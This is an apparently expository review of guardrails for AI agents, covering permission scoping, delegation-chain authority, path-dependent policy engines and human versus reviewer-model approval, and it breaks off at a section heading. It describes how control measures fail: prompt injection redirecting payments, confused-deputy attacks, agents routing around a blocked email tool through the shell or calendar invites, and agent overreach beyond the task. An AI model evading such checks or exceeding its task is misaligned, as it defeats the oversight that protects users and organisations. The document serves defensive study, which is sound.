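# Guardrails for AI agents: monitoring, audit trails, containment and the failure of ungoverned pilots

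## AI agents, autonomy and the controls placed around them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools to complete a task. The tools connect the model to outside systems such as a database, a web browser, an email account or a shell (a text interface for giving commands to a computer). A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have deleted a file or sent an email. Organisations that run agents therefore put guardrails around them, a loose term for any controls that limit, check, record or reverse an agent's actions. Governance is the wider arrangement of controls, owners, rules and records that includes these guardrails.

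Many people in the field think the controls on AI agents lag behind the agents themselves. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the gap between what organisations deploy and what they can demonstrably govern the central obstacle to responsible adoption. This is their own assessment, and two of the three list a company, Kyvvu, among their affiliations. Determining whether missing governance keeps AI projects from getting past a pilot, a limited trial before regular use, requires empirical evidence and some knowledge of what agents do while carrying out a task and what the various controls can do about it.

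### The loop and the path it leaves

Every agent is built around a short loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Ordinary software around the model assembles a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to act on something outside the model. If it produces a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

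The model only produces text. Everything an agent does in the world goes through the software that runs the model's requests, and this software can block them.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first pass, the model requests a run of the tests, and three fail. On the second, it requests the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports that it has finished. The model chose each step after seeing the result of the last; nobody specified the steps or their order. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds in a single turn, which runs from a person's message to the moment the agent stops.

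An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it takes in one run, with their inputs and outputs. Kaptein and colleagues divide these steps into calls to a language model, calls to a tool, and delegations to another agent, which then produces its own path. Outputs from earlier steps become part of the input to later ones, so a step's significance depends on what came before it. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both routine, but reading the database and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak, which checking either step alone would not reveal.

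### Why older controls fit badly

A conventional automated workflow calls the same systems in the same order every time, so someone can read the code, test it, approve it, and expect it to behave the same way in use. Kaptein and colleagues name five properties of agents that prevent this approach from working.

First, an agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. The model also chooses its tools and their inputs during the task. Paths range from a handful of steps to thousands, so the number of points where something could go wrong also varies.

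An agent that can write and run programs can give itself abilities that nobody listed when they approved it. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a small function to send mail directly, bypassing the email tool that carries the checks. They treat this as an emerging concern because most agents in companies cannot run code without restriction, but coding agents normally can. Permission to use the shell lets an agent do a great many things, and coding agents use it often. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and more than 45% of the agents' two million tool calls were shell commands.

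The fifth property is delegation. Suppose a bank keeps its advisory and trading businesses apart, as the law often requires, and runs an agent on each side. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to the trading agent. The reply may leave the advisory agent with information from both sides of the barrier, although neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone. Delegation is already common. In 48% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent. A subagent working for the same user is a much milder case than the bank's, but here too one agent's record no longer covers all of the work.

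Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments and used constructed scenarios. Their main point hardly needs experimental evidence, since a control that looks at one step at a time cannot detect a fault that lies in the sequence. They do not address how often such harmful sequences occur in practice.

### The controls an action meets

The controls below appear roughly in the order they would apply if an agent drafted a quarterly report and then proposed to email it to an outside address.

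- Permissions settle whether the agent can reach the financial database and the email tool at all, but they cannot tell a proper use of the two together from a leak.
- Rule checks compare this particular email with written conditions, such as a ban on outside mail after a read of restricted data, and can stop it before it leaves, provided that somebody foresaw the danger and wrote the rule.
- Approval puts the email before a person, or before a second model acting as reviewer, who can weigh what no rule anticipated but may lack the context to judge it, or in a person's case the patience.
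- Monitoring follows the run as it unfolds and can halt an agent that has begun to go wrong, often only after the first bad step.
- Recording lets people establish afterwards what the agent did and on whose authority, and prevents nothing.
- Containment confines the run to an isolated environment, called a sandbox, which limits how far a bad action reaches but does not stop the agent from misusing whatever is inside.
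- Recovery restores deleted files or reverses a transaction, and can do nothing about an email that somebody has already read.

The list leaves out instructions in the prompt, though they are probably the first thing most people try. A developer can write that the agent must never send customer data without approval, and the agent will then be less likely to do so. Kaptein and colleagues insist that an instruction can do no more than make a violation less likely. The model may misread it or fail to follow it, and an attacker may plant other instructions in a support ticket that the agent opens. A rule can also be lost during a long task. The text that the model reads grows with every pass through the loop, and when it nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that instructions from early in the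 conversation may not survive this, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software sends with every request. The model then continues to receive the rule, but it may still fail to follow it.

In Anthropic's design, the model chooses which tools to call, but the developer's settings, which sit outside the model, determine whether those calls run. A developer can also add a hook, a piece of code that runs before a tool call and can reject it. If it does, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The block stops the action but doesn't remove the goal, so an agent whose email tool is blocked might still send email through a shell if it has one. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated.

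It also matters whether the agent can avoid the check. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine (the software that decides whether an action may run) and might skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine before it runs. They argue that only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. An agent that can write code could in principle bypass checks written into its own code.

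Even controls enforced from outside the agent have limits. The sandbox Bolin describes covers only the shell tool that Codex provides; tools that users connect from other servers must supply their own guardrails. Kaptein and colleagues concede that checking every action before it runs assumes the agent stays inside the governed environment, which they call "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

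### How much autonomy people give agents

Autonomy here means how far an agent may act without a person approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and in the products that customers build on the company's models. Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

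Duration rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models only partly explain the rise, and that people were also coming to trust the tool and trying it on more ambitious work. Anthropic acknowledges that duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

People supervised agents differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

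These seemingly contradictory trends probably have the same cause. By default, Claude Code asked before each action. A new user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it, so has little reason to interrupt the agent midway. A user on auto-approve has given up that checkpoint, so interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent before it finishes. Some of this shift from approving steps to watching the run reflects user preference. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a design for adjustable oversight of coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users wanted check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

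Anthropic's reading of the pattern as a sign of active monitoring is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Much of this is steering, and only some of it can have prevented harm. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering anyway. At a 9% interruption rate, about 91% of turns run without interruption, and we cannot tell from the figures whether anyone was watching them.

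Customers' own agents had less human supervision on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It regards both figures as upper limits because the model it used sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million calls.

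Baumann and colleagues provide an outside check on Claude Code, with data up to September 2026. Their median turn lasted about 20 seconds and their 99.9th percentile 55 minutes, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also reported that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and counts such stops as a kind of oversight. In the open-source sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, by contrast, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The populations differ, so neither figure refutes the other, but an organisation would be unwise to rely on the agent to ask for clarification.

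Company users seem to allow longer runs. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software-analytics firm Jellyfish (writing as jellyfishresearch), put the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes in the spring of 2026 and classed 83% of these longest turns as having low supervision. Both numbers need discounting. Turn length included time when agents were idle, and one run of over three hours was mostly a wait for an automated build to finish. Supervision was measured as the share of a turn's time in which a person was active, which tends to fall as a turn gets longer.

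Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Sessions in which the user showed expert knowledge of the task averaged 12 actions per prompt, and novice sessions about five. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Guardrails have to catch decisions about how to do the work, such as which command to run and which file to change, because people mostly leave these to the agent.

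In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and that users approved 97% of the prompts they did see, a sign of approval fatigue. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions started in a mode where a reviewer model, instead of a person, passes or blocks each action. Letting an agent run without step-by-step consent, which users had previously grown into, is now the default on these subscriptions.

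The heaviest recorded use of agents is inside OpenAI, where staff have unlimited use of the company's own agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point in a single week in June 2026. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on one June day, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that it is an unusual workplace. Outside it, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time. But someone who starts 71 hours of agent work in a day cannot read each command before it runs, so any checks on those commands must come from somewhere else.

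## Permissions and rules checked before an action runs

Permissions fix in advance what a program can reach, so they work without anyone watching. Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It says that a program should have only the rights its job needs. But companies mostly grant permissions by job role, because nobody has time to give employees new permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make this compromise unnecessary. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. It can then withhold any passwords the task doesn't require, so the agent can't misuse them.

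Finding the minimum permissions for a task is hard. A connector, the software link between an agent and something like a mail system, often opens a whole mailbox when the task concerns one thread. Finer permissions help, but there may be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found that 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, could be done with more than one set of permissions, even after every unnecessary permission was removed. The figure for Google was 3%. Each set allowed different operations, so somebody has to choose between them.

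Language models are poor at judging how much access a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), mainstream agents commonly picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and temporary tool failures made this worse.

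Permissions also have to be tied to an identified agent. Many agents run on a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it, so the receiving system can't tell the agent from someone who stole the token. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent with its purpose, owner, risk class, tools and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. The policy engine recomputes the hash when a task starts and rejects the agent if its prompt or tools have changed since registration.

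### Delegated authority

A person with few rights can sometimes get a program with many rights to act for him, which Norm Hardy described in 1988 as the confused deputy problem. To do this with an agent, an attacker only has to write something that the agent will read. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance that lists privilege escalation among the risks of agents. TechInformed reported that the guidance includes a confused deputy scenario, in which the action may look legitimate in the logs because it runs under the trusted agent's identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, which matters more when the prompt comes from another agent.

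When agents hand work to other agents, authority passes down a delegation chain. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a rule for how much of it survives. Each link in the chain records who is delegating, which permissions they hold, when they delegated and for how long. A link can pass on only permissions that it holds, and for no longer than it holds them. When the last agent proposes an action, the policy engine drops every expired permission and takes the intersection of the rest:

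K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set held by the person who starts the chain, Kₙ is the acting agent's set, and K* is the agent's effective authority. Suppose a finance analyst asks a planning agent for some figures, and the planning agent passes the lookup to an executing agent.

| Link | Permissions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Read sales records, read financial records, send internal email, send external email | 17:00 |
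| Planning agent | Read sales records, read financial records, send internal email | 12:00 |
| Executing agent | Read financial records | 10:30 |

At 10:15 the executing agent asks to read the financial records. All three sets contain that permission, so the request succeeds. A request to send external email fails because the analyst never passed that permission to the planning agent. At 10:45 a request to read the records also fails because the executing agent's permission has expired.

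If every link follows the rule, the intersection is the last set in the chain, minus any rights that have expired. Calculating the full intersection is a safeguard for when something has gone wrong. For example, the executing agent might run on a company account that can also edit financial records. A check that looks only at the caller would allow an edit, but Tallam's rule would block it because neither the analyst nor the planning agent held that right.

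The rule doesn't account for later changes, because Tallam's chain records the permissions that each link held at the moment of delegation. If the analyst's manager withdraws her access at 10:10, the record doesn't change, and the executing agent could go on reading until 10:30. Short expiry times limit the damage. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another design for signed delegation chains, checks every link for revoked authority each time it verifies a chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that withdrawing authority in a long chain should interrupt the agents that are already running.

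Tallam claims that shrinking authority rules out the confused deputy, but this holds only when the less-privileged party is a link in the delegation chain. A stranger who plants an instruction in an email is outside that chain, so the engine computes the intersection using the analyst's rights but not the stranger's. If the task needs access to external email, the stranger can misuse that access.

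Few developers get any of these checks by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three frameworks had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The protocol had some protections, such as short-lived tokens, but no way to narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product meant to provide these missing limits. They ran attacks only on LangGraph and assessed the other systems by reading code and specifications.

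They also built a small authorisation broker and simulated a compromised subagent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With narrowed tokens the subagent could reach 1.5 actions on average. With an unrestricted token it could reach all 8,100, but that number is just the size of the simulated environment. The simulation does show that with narrowed tokens the reach depends on the task and stays the same however large the environment grows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds several proposals that shrink authority at each hop, but calls this a design intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

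### Allowed steps, forbidden sequence

Even a well-chosen permission set fails in two ways. One is that a permission may name a tool without limiting its inputs. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a banking task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the standing rent payment to 1,200. The notice also contains a hidden instruction to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission that names only the tool must allow both or neither.

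The other failure concerns order, as when an agent reads the customer database and then emails someone outside the company. To catch this, Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function that takes account of what the agent has already done:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, with its registered purpose and risk class. P is the partial path, the steps completed so far, and s* is the action the agent proposes next. Σ is the organisational state, a shared ledger of facts that no single agent's path contains. For the bank with separate advisory and trading agents, Σ would record that the advisory agent has read about the deal. The output is the probability that the proposed action violates the rule. Identical inputs must always give the same output so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

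Kaptein and colleagues use the running example of an agent that prepares a quarterly report. It reads customer records and a financial database, fetches competitors' prices from the web, draws charts and emails the result to someone outside the company. They give the rules but no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the company labels customer records 4 and financial records 8 on a sensitivity scale that ends at 10. The leak rule applies only to actions that send data outside the company, and its score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far, divided by 10. A second rule limits the length of a run. Its score rises evenly with the number of completed steps and reaches 1 at 50 steps.

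| Proposed action | Access control | Leak rule | Length rule | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read financial database | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fetch competitors' prices | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Draw charts | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Email report outside | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The combined score is the probability of breaking at least one rule, which the engine computes as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)..., with one factor per rule. For the email, this is 1 − (0.2 × 0.92), or about 0.82. For the same email to the same person, the leak rule would have returned 0.4 if the agent had read customer records but no financial ones, and 0 if it had used only public web pages.

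Access control returns 0 in every row because the agent has permission to use every tool. In the framework, access control is the special case that ignores the path. It returns 0 if the agent is permitted to take that type of action and 1 if it isn't, regardless of what the agent did before or what data it is about to send.

Once it has a score, the engine can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or "steer", which means pausing to give the agent a hint or ask a person. For agents in a high-risk class, another rule returns 1 for any external action until the path contains a human approval, and 0 after that. But the leak rule, as Kaptein and colleagues define it, doesn't factor in approvals, so the email would still score 0.82 after a manager approved it. A company would have to rewrite the rule or set its thresholds to account for this.

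All the organisation's agents share a violation budget, B. The engine should get as much useful work done as it can while keeping the expected total of the tasks' final scores at or below B. If its only aim were to stay within the budget, it could block everything. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. The quarterly email's score alone is eight times that budget.

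The arithmetic has two problems. First, the budget counts each task's score at its last step. If the agent emails the report and then writes a closing message to its user, the leak rule scores that message at 0, and the email's score is left out of the total. An organisation could fix this by carrying forward the task's highest score. Second, the combined score is a true probability only if the rules fail independently. Ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65, but if all ten detect the same leak, the right answer may be close to 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single rule would have blocked.

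Tallam handles nearly the same leak without probabilities. Once a session has read confidential material, the engine removes from K* the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session, so the agent no longer has permission to send the email. This rule is easier to check than a score of 0.82, but it also blocks harmless external emails later in the session.

### Seven places to intervene

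Most policy engines check an action once, just before it runs, and either allow or block it. Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's working loop where an engine could intervene.

1. **Plan formation.** The agent settles on what it will do. The engine can spot a confidential read followed by an external email before either has happened.
2. **Context retrieval.** The agent looks for documents or other material. The engine can restrict the search to the files that the task concerns.
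3. **Tool selection.** The agent picks a tool, and the engine checks whether this chain of delegation allows it at this stage.
4. **Argument generation.** The agent has filled in the tool's inputs, such as the recipient of an email, but hasn't sent them.
5. **Action commit.** The call leaves the system. This is the last chance to stop an action without having to repair its effects.
6. **Output return.** The result comes back, and the engine can inspect it before the agent plans its next move.
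7. **Audit emission.** The engine seals a signed record of the decision.

At these points the engine can choose among six responses beyond allow and deny. It can *pause* the run until some condition resolves, such as a fresh check of the delegation chain. *Defer* is much the same but has a deadline, after which the engine has to choose again, and it isn't clear that both are needed. *Escalate* sends the decision to a person or to an agent with more authority. *Narrow* lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, as in the confidential session above.

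*Modify* rewrites what the agent proposed, for example by replacing a customer's account number with a stand-in code. The agent then continues as if it had proposed the new version itself. If the engine removes a recipient from an email without notifying the agent, the agent may wrongly tell its user that the recipient got it. *Roll back* returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and reverses any effects that can be undone.

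For the quarterly report, the engine might narrow the agent's permissions after it reads the financial database, or escalate the email to the analyst's manager. Either seems better than ending the task, which would discard an otherwise good report.

How much of this a company can use depends on the software that runs its agents. Tallam concedes that only action commit is available everywhere, because every tool call passes through it. Few systems expose plan formation, which Tallam considers the most valuable point. Some agents have no complete plan because they pick one tool call at a time, so a plan check would often cover a single step.

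### What the tests measured

Unlike Kaptein and colleagues, Tallam tested a reference implementation of the policy engine, using 5,000 random delegation chains. It computed the right intersection every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to widen authority. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. But the implementation simulated the agent and the company's systems, and Tallam did not run it on a live agent benchmark. The tests show that the code does the set arithmetic correctly and quickly, but they are weak evidence of how many real attacks it would stop. Both papers also come from people with commercial interests. Tallam works at the AI company Kamiwaza, and two of the other paper's authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine of the kind the paper recommends.

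Better evidence on path-dependent rules comes from Google. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new rules for each task before the agent started. The rules specify which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. The model that writes the rules reads the user's request and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so text that an attacker plants there doesn't reach it.

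The researchers then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools, also written afresh for each task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks and the tool list 83% to 87%. The difference was much larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 65% of those attacks and the tool list 32%. Restricting the sequence of calls therefore matters most where tool permissions are least effective, though about a third of the Toolathlon attacks remained possible even with Sapien. Over 80% of the attacks that remained possible on either benchmark involved a question of meaning that no fixed rule could settle,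 such as whether the content of a file that the agent was supposed to write was false.

Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed but had a larger effect on time. Agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 short tasks than agents without rules. On a sample of the longer tasks, they completed 43 of 80 runs, against 45 without rules. Fixed checks took less than a millisecond, in line with Tallam's finding that checking takes little time, but writing the rules took almost two and a half minutes per task on the full set of longer tasks. The average time per task on that set rose from 548 seconds to 679.

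Attack tests miss unneeded access that no attacker happens to try. Sharma and colleagues measured how much of it each defence leaves open by offering tool calls that the 97 AgentDojo tasks didn't need, with more weight on harmful and irreversible ones. A list of permitted tool names let through 36% of the weighted total. Progent, which updates its rules as tool results come in, let through 10% when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules. When the researchers froze Progent's first set of rules, the figure rose to 16%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed barely changed. This evidence that rules should depend on what has already happened is about as direct as any available, at least for short tasks. Updating did make Progent somewhat erratic, as it allowed 16 legitimate calls at one stage of a task and refused the same calls at another.

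Strictness and usefulness were only loosely related. AC4A, which writes its permissions once at the start, left about as much open as Progent (11%), but agents finished only 51% of tasks under it, compared with 88% under Progent. A company that looked only at how many attacks each product blocks would miss this difference in task completion.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division, 2026) presents a test set in which every violation uses a tool the agent is permitted to use. The paper compares putting the company's policy in the agent's prompt with having a separately trained guard model check the agent's calls. The guard reduced the attack success rate by 40% to 44% relative to the prompt alone, and rejected fewer legitimate calls.

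### Who writes the rules

Kaptein and colleagues expect compliance officers to pick rules from a library of templates and fill in the settings. They want a score of 0.7 to mean that the action is a violation seven times in ten. Checking that would require a large collection of past runs in which people had marked the real violations, and they acknowledge that nobody has one on the necessary scale. Kyvvu's own engine treats the scores as indicators of severity. The 0.8 in the quarterly report came from dividing 8 by 10, both of which somebody chose. Until organisations calibrate their scores, a budget of 0.1 expected violations is an adjustable setting and doesn't predict how many violations will occur.

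Rules written by a language model can also be wrong. Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien's rules were sometimes too tight because the model had to guess what the data would look like. One rule required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed it as "London Luxury". On the short benchmark, 11 of the 20 tasks in which Sapien blocked something ended in failure. Other rules were too broad, naming a folder where they should have named a file. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" almost inevitably leads to broad rules. People can also write overly broad allow-rules to get rid of permission prompts.

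General-purpose tools are harder to control with rules. A rule can restrict the recipient and amount of a payment, but it can't easily determine what an arbitrary program will do. Tiffany and colleagues took the general Python tool away from every agent in their longer benchmark and made Sapien restrict which shell commands its agents could run. Developers of coding agents can hardly do the same, because those agents do so much of their work through the shell. For them, a sandbox probably has to provide much of the protection that rules provide elsewhere.

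A rule may also name one action when it is meant to control an effect that other actions can produce. If a company requires approval before an agent sends external email, the agent could still add an outside guest to a meeting, and the calendar would send the guest an invitation with all the details. Similarly, a support agent that needs approval for large refunds could issue several small credits. Tallam proposes attaching the requirement to the effect, such as sending information outside or paying out money, so that it covers every tool that can produce the effect. Someone still has to identify those tools. In the quarterly-report table, for example, fetching competitors' prices scored 0 on the leak rule, although a web request can carry data out in the address it requests.

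That list of tools goes out of date whenever someone adds a connector, and sensitivity labels go out of date as the contents of a database change. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a rule may also allow a call even though the evidence behind the call has gone stale. Kaptein and colleagues propose re-registering an agent after every change, which at least gives someone an occasion to review its rules. They also recommend running each new rule in a flag-only mode first, where the engine logs what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This trial will show a company which legitimate work the rule would stop, but it is much less likely to reveal a route that nobody thought to write a rule about, like the meeting invitation.

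## Approval by people and by reviewer models

In per-action approval, the software shows the user each proposed command or message and runs or sends it only if the user agrees. This relies on the user's judgement to catch problems that the rules don't cover. For example, a person who reads a meeting invitation before an agent sends it may notice that it would give confidential figures to an outside guest, even if no rule mentions invitations.

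### Why people stop reading the prompts

A long task can produce hundreds of approval prompts, nearly all of them harmless. People come to expect this and read the prompts less closely, which is called approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that approval defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

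Even a careful reader may not learn much from an approval prompt, because the effect of the command it shows often depends on files it doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard command that follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. The user sees the same prompt whether the Makefile deletes only the build folder or deletes the source code and its history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some incidents counted in both groups.

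People also avoid approval prompts by writing allow-rules. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to launch another Codex session with its safeguards off.

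Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether users catch dangerous prompts requires showing them some.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

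Anthropic used a research vendor to test whether people would approve dangerous commands. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, the setting in which a reviewer model takes the user's place.

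The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
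| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode, the tester or both blocked 943 commands, and neither blocked the other 110. Adding the tester to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which are the ones a second reviewer most needs to catch. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of six. The commands that auto mode missed probably also looked the least alarming to people.

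Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session doesn't explain why testers missed most of the commands even at the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, or they may not have recognised the commands as dangerous. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

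Anthropic sells auto mode, paid for the experiment and used the result to justify a new default. The testers had none of their own code at risk and could reasonably have felt that nothing in the study environment needed protecting. Anthropic also reported no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Only a large bias could reverse a gap this wide, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how much developers catch on systems they care about.

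People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Their task was much easier than that of a developer facing the hundredth shell command of the day, because the prompts described each action in plain words, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Even so, 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was helpful but not part of the task.

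### Expert review of rare actions

Anthropic's experiment shows that coders usually approve a single dangerous command when it appears among dozens of routine ones. It doesn't test an engineer who is responsible for a production database, gets one request a week to change it, and has time to investigate. A tester worn down by prompts would add the 0.6 points, but a person who saw only the few actions that matter might add much more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

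There is little direct evidence on how well such a person would do. For a second group in Yan's study, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so cutting the number of prompts by almost half produced no visible improvement. But neither group saw many prompts, and none of the participants were experts.

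High stakes alone don't seem to make people careful either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, including 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions this way (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much each developer used agents. These are self-reports, and they don't show why the groups differ. But an organisation that depends on a person for rare decisions shouldn't assume that the person reads each request. It could check by occasionally including a harmless test request among the real ones, much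 as Anthropic's vendor did.

### Approving plans and approving actions

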